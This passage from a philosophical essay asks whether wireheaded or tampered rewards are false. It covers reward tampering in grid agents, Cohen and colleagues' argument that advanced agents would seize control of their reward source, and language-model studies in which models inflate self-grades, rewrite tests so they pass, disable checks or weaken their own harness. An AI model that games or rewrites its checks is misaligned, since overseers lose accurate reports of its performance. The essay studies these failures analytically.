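| 1 | 0 | Both | No |

Three possibilities remain, and the robot can't rule out any of them by returning to the shower, however many times it does so, because it learns the shower's reward only in the shower, where any fault would be active. Everitt and colleagues write that such a state "will never have its false claim of high reward challenged".

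The robot does better if it can learn about one place while it is in another, perhaps from a person's evaluation. Suppose that at most one place is corrupt, and that the robot receives the same report in the kitchen and in the shower, that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1. The report must be right, because it could be wrong only if both places were corrupt. If the two reports disagreed, the robot would need a third. Reports in the kitchen and a hallway that the shower is worth 0 would outweigh a report in the shower that it is worth 1. In general, the robot needs reports from either one place that it knows to be safe or more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. Buckner's theory relies on this kind of cross-checking, which a learner with only r and V cannot do.

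An agent that treats reward as evidence of something else, as de Font-Reaulx's Bayesian agent does, can still do badly. The 2017 paper compares an agent that maximises observed reward with one that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward. With ten doubtful states, there are environments in which each agent loses 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step in the long run. The second agent settles on whichever observed reward is the best evidence of a high true reward, but it cannot tell when corruption has produced that reward. It needs further evidence about which states are corrupt.

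### Changing the function or its inputs

A program called the reward function usually calculates an artificial agent's reward from information about the world. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish tampering with this function from tampering with its inputs. They do not count the boat's circling as tampering, because the boat exploited a badly chosen score without interfering with how the game calculated it. They thought most agents of the time were incapable of serious tampering, but language models have since altered their own scores.

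Their running example is an agent that pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid. The designers want it to bring diamonds to a goal area, so they intend a reward of +1 for each diamond there and −1 for each rock. In one version, two tiles on the grid store these values, and stepping on a tile switches its value between +1 and −1. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both to +1 and brings both diamonds and rocks to the goal area. In another version, the reward function counts the diamonds that the agent's camera sees, and the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens.

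The taped pictures make the reward false, because the function counts correctly but the diamonds it counts aren't there. Switching the tile changes the reward function itself. There really is a rock in the goal area, and the present function makes it worth +1, so this reward is false only if we still judge it by the function that the designers intended.

The 2019 paper treats Olds and Milner's electrodes as a case of tampering with the reward function, and virtual reality as a case of tampering with its inputs. The electrode fits awkwardly, because it doesn't change what counts as rewarding but produces the reward signal without any evaluation. The paper's definition still covers this, since it includes tampering with the function's output.

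Whether a change to the reward function counts as tampering depends on the designers' assumptions as well as the change itself. In the example, the function starts out wrong, with diamonds at −1 and rocks at +1. If the agent passes a tile where the user stands, the user corrects both values. The agent could also change the diamond value to +1 by stepping on the tile that stores it. Everitt and colleagues count the agent's change as tampering and the user's as a correction, although both give diamonds the same value, because the designers assumed the agent would stay off that tile.

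### From nine to zero

Suppose an agent has learnt to expect a reward of 1. It then sets its reward to 10 and leaves it there, although the outcome it was supposed to bring about is still worth 1. With α = 0.5 and no later reward, the first error is 10 − 1 = 9, and V rises to 5.5. The next error is 4.5, then 2.25, and it continues to halve towards zero. The last column of the table shows another agent, which holds the error signal itself at 9.

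| Step | δ with reward set to 10 | V afterwards | Correct δ if it is about the outcome | V if δ is held at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 7.75 | −4.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 8.88 | −6.75 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 9.44 | −7.88 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 9.72 | −8.44 | 23.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 9.99 | −8.98 | 46 |

Once a wireheading agent's predictions have settled, it therefore has a high reward and no positive error. If an agent instead holds its own error signal fixed, its predictions never settle, as in Redish's original model of cocaine.

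The errors in the second column are all true if δ is about the reward input, but if δ is about the outcome, they are all false by 9, however small they get. An error of zero means that things went as predicted, but by the tenth step the agent predicts almost 10 and the outcome is worth 1. If someone then restored the original reward, the error would be about −9, which would be true on both readings.

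An agent could also keep its errors at 9 by raising the reward at every step, from 10 to 14.5 to 19. Ring and Orseau's agents can't do this because their reward cannot exceed 1. An agent that maximises reward would also have no reason to keep its errors high for their own sake, since a reward of 10 counts as much the thousandth time as the first.

This arithmetic assumes that V changes only after the reward arrives. An agent that plans ahead may raise its prediction as soon as it discovers that it can tamper. The positive error then occurs at the discovery, just as the monkeys' dopamine response moved to the light, and the reward itself produces no error.

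### The number on the box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent can never separate "the message from the referent". Suppose its designers give it a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward is what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because every reward the agent observes is also one that someone has sent.

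The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Two hypotheses explain all past rewards equally well. The first is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the second is that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper that says 0.9 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. If it gets a reward of 0.9, the first hypothesis is wrong. The agent then has reason to use all available resources to make sure the camera always sees a 1. Cohen and Hutter expect this to include protecting the camera from asteroids and people, which is why they think such an agent would be dangerous.

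The argument assumes that the agent forms good hypotheses about where its reward comes from and understands the value of testing them. Testing must also have little downside, and the agent must not start with a very strong bias towards the first hypothesis. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that the last assumption probably fails for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and sends out rewards, so the program would have no reason to test the second. But an agent that works in the real world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the second hypothesis adds little complexity.

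The designers could try to rule out the paper by pressing a button that means "this is not your real reward". Cohen replies that the agent could then adopt a slightly more complicated hypothesis that fits the new evidence: reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He thinks it is worth studying whether many such complications could make the hypothesis too unlikely for the agent to consider.

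This closely resembles the disjunction problem. Past rewards came with both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so they do not determine which one the reward represents. If the number on the paper also counts, the reward seems to mean "0.9 on the box, or 0.9 on a piece of paper in front of it". Cohen takes his terms from the related problem of distal content, which is whether a signal represents a distant cause or one closer to the receiver.

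But the agent's experiment shows what causes the reward, whereas the philosopher is asking what the reward represents. Burnt toast can set off a fire alarm, but the alarm still means fire. Similarly, the agent can be right that its reward follows the camera while the reward still represents the number on the box. The result with the paper would then be an example of misrepresentation, not evidence that the reward had meant something else all along.

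Cohen and colleagues' agent doesn't need this distinction if its goal is simply to receive reward, because it only has to learn what produces more reward. An agent whose goal was the thing the reward represents would have to learn what that thing is from something other than the rewards.

### What the designers meant

Unlike dopamine, an artificial reward has a meaning that people intended, as Dretske's doorbell does. Whoever pointed the camera at the box presumably meant the reward to match the number on the box. If so, the reward is 0.3 too high when the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 0.9, whatever the agent concludes from its experiment.

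This answer works only if the designers' intention is specific enough. In the boat race, someone decided that hitting targets should earn points, and someone wanted the boat to win. Each point in the lagoon was a true report that the boat had hit a target, and was false only as a report of progress in the race. Everitt and colleagues say in the 2017 paper that the true reward might depend on the boat's final position or on its time, according to what the designers intended. The designers may never have chosen between the two, in which case their intentions don't determine whether a slow win deserves a high reward.

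Suppose two laboratories build the same agent from identical code, one to collect diamonds and the other to demonstrate that agents will tamper with their rewards. Both agents tape pictures of diamonds to their cameras and receive the same reward. If the designers' intention determines what the reward means, the reward is false in the first laboratory and may well be true in the second. Such a difference is acceptable for two identical alarm bells, one installed to warn of fire and the other to announce lunch, because people use the bells as signals. It is less plausible for a reward that the agent itself uses as a signal, since both agents make the same calculations for the same reasons. The designers' intention can make the reward false as a message to the designers, but it doesn't follow that either agent is misinformed.

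On a theory like Millikan's, the answer depends on what the designers built the agent to do with the reward. If they built the learning rule to make the agent better at collecting diamonds, a reward for taped pictures prevents the rule from doing that, which gives some support to calling the reward false in the first laboratory. But the only difference between the two agents is still what their designers intended.

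Designers can build an agent to pursue the reward function they intended. The 2019 paper describes agents that treat this function as hidden and use information from people as evidence about it. In the grid, such an agent visits the user as soon as it can, to find out whether it should be collecting rocks or diamonds. The agent learns nothing about what the user wants from a message it knows is forged, so it gains nothing by forging one. A forged message that did fool the agent would mislead it about the reward function it is pursuing.

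However, the designers have to tell the agent how people's behaviour relates to what they want, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so cannot learn this from experience. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the designers get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The designers' intention therefore determines what the signal means for the agent only if they build an agent that uses the signal to find out what they intended.

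### Judging the future by present standards

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should use its present reward function to judge every future it considers. Suppose the rock tile sets the reward for each rock at −1, the diamond tile sets the reward for each diamond at +1, and two rocks and two diamonds are within reach. If the agent changes the rock tile to +1 and collects everything, the new function will give it 4. But the present function scores that future at 2 − 2 = 0, and scores collecting only the diamonds at 2. An ordinary reward maximiser therefore tampers with the tile, while Schmidhuber's agent leaves it alone and collects only the diamonds.

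Such an agent may also protect the wrong reward function. If it starts with a function that rewards rocks, it can foresee that meeting the user would lead it to collect diamonds later, which its present function counts as a loss. So it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The 2019 paper describes an alternative agent that plans as though its present function will govern all its later choices. This agent has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. In the example, it passes the user, gets the correct values and collects diamonds.

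Neither version prevents tampering with the inputs, because a function that counts diamonds in a photograph can still count those in a picture taped to the lens. Bill Hibbard proposes calculating reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of from what it observes. An agent that taped up the picture would know that no diamond is there, so it would get no reward. Hibbard acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that such an agent needs an accurate model of its environment. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

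The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. The pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1) might mean that the agent is 90% sure there is a diamond or 90% sure there isn't, depending on how it stores its beliefs. If the function misinterprets them, the agent gets a reward for a diamond it does not believe is there. This reward is more clearly false than those in the earlier cases, because it conflicts with the agent's own beliefs as well as its designers' wishes.

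### Wanting reward a little

Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, argues that an agent that learns from reward and plans ahead is generally not trying to maximise reward. He imagines an agent that desires things in its model of the world, such as food or friendship. The learning rule, which he pictures as a simple-minded "demon" inside the agent, adjusts these desires whenever the reward differs from what the agent expected. This keeps the desires roughly in line with past rewards, but the agent still wants things like food rather than the reward itself.

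The agent may also come to want reward itself, if it happens to be thinking about the reward signal when it gets more reward than it predicted. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong drive, in which it cares about nothing else. If wanting reward is like wanting to feel good, humans mostly have the weak drive, because almost everyone wants to feel good but few people care about nothing else.

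Byrnes calls one reason to expect a weak drive "finders keepers". Suppose a child learns that candy gives a reward of 1, then grows up and learns that certain signals in the brain predict the same reward. The thought of candy already predicts the reward, so Kamin's blocking effect keeps the thought of the brain signals from gaining any value. An agent could therefore accept that its reward depends on what the camera sees without wanting to control the camera.

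This protection lasts only while the reward is no larger than the agent predicts. If the agent once tampers and gets 10 where it expected 1, the error is 9, and the demon may credit the tampering for it. An agent that foresaw this might refuse to tamper. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream changed, but would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. Similarly, an agent that cares about diamonds has a reason to avoid an experience that would make it care about something else.

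### Reward without a message

The hosts of Hear This Idea also put to Cohen an argument by the AI researcher Alex Turner, that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. They compare training to breeding dogs. If a breeder repeatedly picks whichever of ten puppies is best at a task and breeds from it, later generations will be good at the task, even though no dog ever gets a treat or needs to know that the selection is happening. An agent shaped this way by training might be good at getting reward without having any idea what reward is.

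Cohen replies that in some tasks an agent has to work out its goal as it goes along. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to learn what counts as success in each game, perhaps by watching the score, and it could tamper with whatever it watches. He also doubts that an agent could be far better than any human at getting reward without trying to get it.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since it selected people for leaving descendants and few of us pursue that goal directly. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can test a trait only on real lives. For instance, it has not had time to adapt us to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test an agent on imagined cases and remove whatever failed to maximise reward there.

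This reply is convincing for agents that must keep watching a score, but less convincing for an agent that has already learnt a stable goal, such as winning at chess. Cohen would say that this agent believes reward comes from winning, while others would say that it wants to win. He regards these as two descriptions of the same thing. The remaining disagreement is about how often training produces agents that would never consider another source of reward, and a mathematical argument about ideal agents cannot settle that.

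Turner's view also changes what could be misinformed. In many training set-ups, only the training algorithm receives the reward, which it uses to strengthen whatever led the agent to act as it did. The agent is then in the same position as the dogs, and a tampered reward gives it no information, true or false. The consumer is the training algorithm, which its designers built to make the agent better at a task, so a tampered reward could give the algorithm a false report of how well the agent did. If the reward is only an instruction to strengthen certain behaviour, a tampered reward is a bad instruction rather than a false report.

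## Language models that alter their own scores

Turner's picture, in which reward shapes an agent that never receives it, fits the usual training of language models well. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then often train it further by reinforcement. The model writes an answer, and an outside program scores it, for instance by checking a mathematical result or running some code. The training program subtracts a baseline, b, which may simply be a running average of recent scores. It uses the difference to adjust the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model responds:

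error = r − b

change in weights = learning rate × (r − b) × the direction that makes this answer more likely

If b = 0.5, an answer that scores 0.8 gives an error of +0.3 and becomes more likely, while one that scores 0.3 gives an error of −0.2 and becomes less likely. The error has the same form as δ in Shea's simplified learner, with b in place of V. It is also compensable, because b rises as the scores improve.

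The program scores an answer only after the model has finished it, so the reward makes no difference to how the model processed that input, as Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*. Williams (2026) adds in *Do bots feel bad?* that the reward can change the weights without the model representing it. A burst of dopamine reaches other neurons in the same brain, whereas r − b stays in the training program, where the weight-update rule uses it. An inflated score could therefore misinform this rule, or developers who use the scores to check whether training is working, but not the model.

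### A model that marks its own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and, as above, trained the model on the difference between the reward and a running average. In one condition, an outside measure set the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was the reward.

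When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed at about 0.05. With outside scoring, both were about 0.20. The true score measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, so 0.20 is not necessarily bad. Grades exceeded true scores by about 0.92 for summaries, compared with about 0.20 for film reviews. The models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when their grades didn't affect the reward, so letting the grades set the reward added roughly 0.37. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. These were small models with a very easy way to cheat, and larger ones may behave differently.

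A grade, unlike a dopamine burst, is a number given in answer to a question about quality. A grade of 0.95 for a summary worth 0.05 is therefore false, like any other wrong statement. It is less obvious whether a false grade makes the *error* false. Suppose a model writes a good summary worth 0.3 and a poor one worth 0.1, and b is the average of the two scores it receives.

| Scores received | Good summary | Poor summary | b | Error for good | Error for poor |
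|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Both 0.5 too high | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Only the poor one inflated | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Both at the maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If both scores are 0.5 too high, so is the baseline, and the errors are the same as with accurate scores. If only the poor summary gets an inflated score, the errors have the wrong sign, and training makes poor summaries more likely. If every summary gets 1, every error is zero, and the model learns nothing more about summarising.

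When a model grades its own answers, the grades probably inflate unevenly at first and then approach the maximum of 1. Early on, answers with generous grades beat answers with modest ones, so generous grades become more common. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, the error is close to 0. This error is true as a comparison of grades, but it is false as a comparison of summaries whenever one summary is better than another.

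### Altered scores and badly chosen ones

Suppose developers score a program by running five tests on it. One model rewrites the tests so that they always pass. Another leaves the tests alone and writes a program that returns the five expected results and fails on every other input. Both get full marks. The second model's score is true if it means that the program passed the developers' tests, but false if it means that the program works. The first model's score is false even in the first sense, because the model replaced the developers' tests with its own.

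Everitt and colleagues made the same distinction when they declined to count the boat's circling as tampering. Africa and Ting use "wireheading" for interfering with the measurement, and they call exploiting a badly chosen measure ordinary reward hacking. Only interference clearly corrupts the signal, although the training program may receive the same number in both cases.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports both kinds of failure in an experiment. Çağatan and Zhao turned small grid puzzles into text and gave them to four language models, for 100 episodes of up to 50 moves each. The relevant puzzles each have an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what the designers want. The prompts did not explain the goal or the reward.

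In Tomato Watering, the agent can water tomatoes or step on a tile that makes every tomato look watered. The observed reward counts tomatoes that only look watered, just as the agent's camera in the diamond example counted taped pictures as diamonds. GPT-5-mini's observed reward averaged 13.26, but its hidden reward averaged 3.41. For Qwen3-235B-Instruct, both were 5.01.

In Boat Race, the agent gets a reward for crossing arrows on a circuit. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two squares, collecting the reward from the same arrow. Its hidden reward was 12.66, compared with 48.42 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. Like the boat's points in the lagoon, GPT-5-mini's rewards were accurate, since they correctly recorded the arrows it crossed.

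The researchers had not told the models what to do, so the results do not show that any of them was trying to raise its score. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Reinforcement training raised the observed reward in smaller models, but their hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell.

Agents that write and run code have more ways to interfere with their own scores. Denison and colleagues gave an early demonstration of reward tampering by language models in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites this study and later ones in which agents disabled checks, leaked the correct answers or falsified intermediate results.

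Researchers at Anthropic have found that such behaviour depends partly on a model's internal state. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) identifies patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. When the researchers added the pattern for "desperate" to the model's activity as it worked, reward hacking became more frequent, but reward hacking includes exploiting a flawed score as well as altering a good one.

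### Whether the standard can move

The self-graded rewards are false if we judge them by the designers' purpose. The update rule is meant to improve the summaries, and a reward of 0.95 for a summary that should have scored 0.05 represents a bad summary as a good one. But on many theories, a signal's content depends on selection, and training is a kind of selection. If inflated scores have shaped a model for long enough, perhaps the system's function is now to get high scores. Selection does change functions in this way. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before selection for flight gave them a second use.

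The grades in Africa and Ting's experiment are a possible example. For 500 rounds, training favoured high grades whatever the quality of the summary, so the model now produces a grade of 0.95 because such grades brought reward. On a theory that looks only at why the model produces the grade, it may no longer be an estimate of quality. (Training did not favour accurate grades in the condition where grades didn't count either, because the reward ignored them.)

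On Millikan's theory, what a signal means also depends on its consumer. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest begs for food, and the warblers feed it. Selection has long favoured the cuckoo's call, but warblers respond to begging because doing so has fed their own chicks. To the warblers, the call still means that a warbler chick is hungry, and it is still false. The update rule is the consumer of the grades, as the warblers are of the call. Inflated grades have never helped it do what its designers built it to do, so they remain false for it, however long training continues.

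The standard could change if selection acted on the consumer too. This might happen in agents that revise their own "harness", the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and checks. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* warns that later versions inherit these revisions, so failures can accumulate. Suppose the third version of an agent weakens a check, which raises its score from 0.6 to 0.9, and the system keeps that version for its score. Forty versions later, the weak check is still there because it gives high scores, and the rest of the harness has developed around it. A theory based on selection would then give some reason to count 0.9 as correct for this system. The developers would still call that score false, and if they tested the agent independently and discarded it, selection would favour accurate checks again.

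### Rewards that the model reads

Someone can also write a reward into the text that a model reads. Butlin describes a system that receives a record of its past observations, actions and rewards, and uses it to choose better actions without changing its weights. In other set-ups, a model repeatedly revises its work in response to another model's scores. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), these scores can keep rising while the quality of the work falls. A false score of this kind does misinform the model, much as a teacher's wrong mark misinforms a student.

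In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used rewards in text to find out whether a model keeps an internal estimate of how well it is doing. They fed 300 prepared conversations to the model Qwen3-8B. In each, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and gets +1 or −1 for each attempt. They then compared the model's activity before and after the words that satisfied the rule, in the first paragraph the player wrote after discovering it. They averaged the differences to get a direction, which they call the value axis.

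Activity along this axis also varied as expected in other tasks. On competition math problems, it was higher when the model rated its answer as correct, and it dropped just before the model changed course with a word like "Wait". It was higher for working code than for corrupted versions of the same code.

Jiang and colleagues then gave the model 400 unfinished solutions and asked whether each would reach the right answer. When they steered the model upwards along the axis, it answered "yes" more often about the same solutions. Steering changes something like V, not r. It doesn't make every estimate false, because more confidence may be more accurate when a solution is on course.

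Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use a method that makes it possible to check whether a language model's error signal is correct. They let a model finish the same partial answer many times and count how often it succeeds. If 2 out of 10 attempts succeed from the start of a paragraph and 7 out of 10 from its end, the correct value has risen from 0.2 to 0.7, so with γ = 1 the correct δ for that paragraph is +0.5. No comparable measurement exists for a rat or a cocaine user.

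Xu and colleagues could predict these errors from a small fraction of the model's units, which they call "dopamine neurons". In their examples, the units' activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. But researchers can often read information from a model that the model does not use. If nothing in the model responds to these units as a measure of error, then on Millikan's theory their activity has no consumer, so it cannot be false.

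There is better evidence that the model uses the units that predict value. Xu and colleagues switched off the top 1% of these units in each of four early layers, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, but only to 74.6% when they switched off random units instead. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units may simply have unusually strong activity.

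It is also hard to tell whether steering has changed an estimate, which can be false, or an instruction, which is neither true nor false. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the direction for a model's confidence in an answer from the direction for its commitment to that answer. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet steering for confidence changed how likely the model was to follow a proposed answer with "Wait" or "But". So when steering makes a model stop rechecking its work, it may have raised the model's estimate of success or strengthened something more like the instruction "carry on".

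Training can also change what raises the estimate. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 models to pick an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. Before training, the chosen word had the highest value on the list in 21% of trials, about chance level. After training, it did in 36.2%. The researchers then told 20 of these models to use their chosen word when naming things in a computer program. The models wrote fewer comments and explained less, as they did when the researchers steered them towards high value.

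This is a small example of drift. A higher estimate is correct in the list task, because training rewarded picking "grapefruit", but calling a variable "grapefruit" in the programming task doesn't help the program work. If the estimate is about the program, it is too high, even though no one has tampered with anything.

### High evaluations without success

A model can come to represent what earns reward in training even if the reward is never part of its input. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models to navigate a text-based maze. They rewarded the models for reaching one emoji and penalized them for reaching another, choosing emojis with no obvious emotional associations. After training, the models' activity patterns for rewarded and punished moves pointed in nearly opposite directions.

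Adding the "reward" pattern made a model more confident and more positive in tone on unrelated questions, while adding the "punishment" pattern made it express self-doubt repeatedly. The patterns had the same effects on models that had never been exposed to the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that training connects rewarded moves to the model's existing representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals. Adding the reward pattern can therefore activate this representation in a model that has achieved nothing. Williams replies that the experiment does not show the model learning from this activation the way an animal learns from reward.

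Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied choices instead. They found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. Adding this direction to the description of one task and subtracting it from the other raised the chance that the model chose the first to about 0.99, and reversing the signs lowered it to about 0.01. A random direction had no effect. However, Williams notes that removing the direction hardly changed the model's ordinary choices, and that steering did not work in a larger model.

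It is hard to say what would make such a rating false. The model normally rates harmless tasks above harmful ones, but it reversed that order when Gilg and colleagues told it to play an evil character, so the standard for judging a rating apparently depends on the character. A steered rating could count as false if it differs from the rating the same character would otherwise give. But one could equally say that steering has given the character a new preference, which isn't a mistake.

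Sofroniew and colleagues produced a similar effect with emotions. They had Claude choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players. Adding the pattern for "blissful" to the descriptions of some activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, although the activities themselves hadn't changed. On the usual Elo scale, this means Claude would choose an activity about 77% of the time over one that previously had the same score.

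The model uses the same patterns for other people's emotions, so steering them may not create a false report of how the model itself is doing. Sofroniew and colleagues think the patterns represent whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage, not a lasting state of the model. So steering might misrepresent a dull task as blissful without representing anything about the model. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) gives a more direct example of such misrepresentation. Steering changed the emotion that models attributed to a text, usually with more than 80% success, while largely preserving the text's meaning.

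Researchers can also raise a model's evaluations from outside. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* describes texts and images that a program optimised until models strongly preferred them to the alternatives. These "euphorics" also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness and made their replies more cheerful, although the models had not succeeded at anything. In contrived choices, models picked a euphoric text over saving a human life.

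To people, the euphoric images look like noise, but models falsely describe them as showing kittens, baby pandas and smiling faces. If the high evaluation depends on these descriptions, it is based on a mistake, as the reward for taped pictures of diamonds was. One of the euphoric texts, however, lists warm sunlight, fresh bread and laughing friends. These are pleasant, so a positive evaluation of the text is accurate. It would be false only if it meant that the model was enjoying them.

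Williams warns that such ratings may reflect role-play or a judgement about the text. If a model is playing a happy character, "I am happy" isn't a false report, just as an actor's line isn't. Researchers could adapt the test suggested for patients with electrodes by telling a model that an image is optimised noise and asking it to rate the image again. If the rating fell, it probably depended on the model's interpretation of the image. If the rating stayed high, it might persist like a visual illusion, or it might never have been about the image's contents.

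## What each verdict implies for the value of a wireheaded state

A language model may feel nothing when it rates an image highly, but Synofzik's patient certainly felt something when his electrode ran at 4 volts, and he liked it. Many people would still hesitate to say that the current had made his life better. One possible reason is that his happiness was false, because nothing in his life had improved.

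The earlier cases don't give enough support to the claim that a wireheaded state is worth less because it is false. Most of the falsehoods so far were in signals, such as a dopamine burst or a stored value, and a false signal can have effects that aren't false. If burnt toast sets off a fire alarm and people run out into the rain, they still get wet. Similarly, a false dopamine burst might cause a pleasure that is neither true nor false, or no pleasure at all if Berridge is right that dopamine produces wanting rather than pleasure. To support the claim, one has to show that the pleasure itself is false and that false pleasures are worth less.

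### Plato's false pleasures

In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates argues that pleasures can be false in the way that beliefs can. Protarchus, who is defending the life of pleasure, replies that when someone enjoys a mistaken thought, the thought is false but the pleasure isn't. Socrates' main example is a man who pictures himself owning a great deal of gold and delights in the picture. If the gold will never come, Socrates calls the delight false. He accepts that the man really is pleased, just as a person with a false belief really does believe something, but the man is pleased about something that isn't so.

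Socrates also thinks that a pleasure can seem bigger than it is when compared with a pain, just as nearby things look bigger than distant ones. He counts the excess as false. Finally, he says that people mistake the absence of pain for pleasure.

Each of these has a counterpart in drug use or brain stimulation. The man with the gold resembles the cocaine user whose brain expects 5 from a dealer who can supply only 2. The volunteers on L-DOPA enjoyed small wins as much as large ones, so part of their pleasure seems excessive in Socrates' sense. Synofzik's patient may have partly mistaken relief from anxiety for pleasure.

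Protarchus's reply is still the natural one for a hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself. If pleasure is a sensation that merely accompanies a thought, like a warm glow, then only the thought can be false. For Socrates to be right that the pleasure can be false too, the pleasure itself must be about the gold.

### "This is good" and "More of this!"

Two current theories of valence agree with Socrates that pleasure has content of its own. According to evaluativism, an experience is pleasant because it represents something as good. Carruthers (2023) defends this theory in *On Valence* and takes "good" to mean adaptive. On this view, an animal's pleasure in eating an apple represents the apple as helping it survive and reproduce, although the animal needs no concept of survival or reproduction. Cutter and Tye had already proposed that pain hurts because it represents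 a condition of the body as bad.

According to imperativism, an experience is pleasant because its content is a command. In Martínez's version, the pleasure of eating an apple means "Get more of this apple!" and a backache means "Get less of this damage!" Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, argue instead that the command is about the experience itself, so a pleasure means "More of me!" and a pain means "Less of me!" *Loopy regulations* (2019), by the same philosophers, illustrates this with morning coffee. The pleasure of the first sip moves us to take another, which brings more of the same pleasure.

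Suppose an electrode gives someone the whole experience of eating an apple, including the pleasure, when there is no apple.

| Theory | Content of the pleasure | Status when there is no apple |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluativism | "This apple is good" | False |
| Imperativism about the world | "Get more of this apple!" | A command that nobody can carry out |
| Imperativism about the experience | "More of me!" | A command that another press of the button carries out |

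Only evaluativism implies that the pleasure is false, since the other views treat pleasure as a command, and commands can't be false. Martínez can still find fault with the electrode, because if the pleasure commands someone to get more apple, they could press the button all day without doing so. Barlassina and Khan Hayward can't make this objection, because they think the pleasure commands more of itself, which each press produces.

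The evaluativist's verdict depends on what "good" means. If it means adaptive, the pleasure of cocaine is false, but so is the pleasure of sex with contraception. If it means good for the person, and enjoyment counts as part of that good, some pleasures would make themselves true. Electrode stimulation that caused harmless enjoyment would be good for the person, so a pleasure that represented the stimulation as good would be accurate.

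Martínez and Barlassina (2026) argue for imperativism in *The informational profile of valence*. As a rule of thumb, they count a state as a command if it carries more information about behaviour than about the world and arises closer to action than to the senses. For example, an instruction to move the hand carries a lot of information about what a person will do next but little about the world, while seeing a tree does the reverse. Both authors think valence fits the two criteria for a command.

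Suppose an animal likes any fruit when hungry, dislikes any fruit when full, and keeps eating only while it likes the taste. It is equally likely to be hungry or full. If we learn that it is enjoying its food, we gain one bit of information about whether it will go on eating, and none about whether the food is an apple or a pear. We also gain one bit about whether the food is good for it now, because fruit is good for this animal when it is hungry and not when it is full. Martínez and Barlassina hold that a state with equal information about behaviour and the world has both imperative and descriptive content. So in this example, their test supports imperativism only if we leave value out of the facts about the world, which an evaluativist will refuse to do.

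Carruthers similarly argues that valence has its role in decisions and learning because it reliably carries information about what is adaptive, so it should count as representing what is adaptive, whether or not it is also a command. He also objects to both versions of imperativism. When a bear approaches, the brain's assessment of the bear causes both the urge to run and the unpleasantness of fear, and neither causes the other. A command to get away from the bear is therefore part of the urge, not of the unpleasantness. If the command is instead about the experience, and all decisions rest on valence, then we make every decision for the sake of our own experiences, and an electrode would directly supply what we had been aiming at in every decision.

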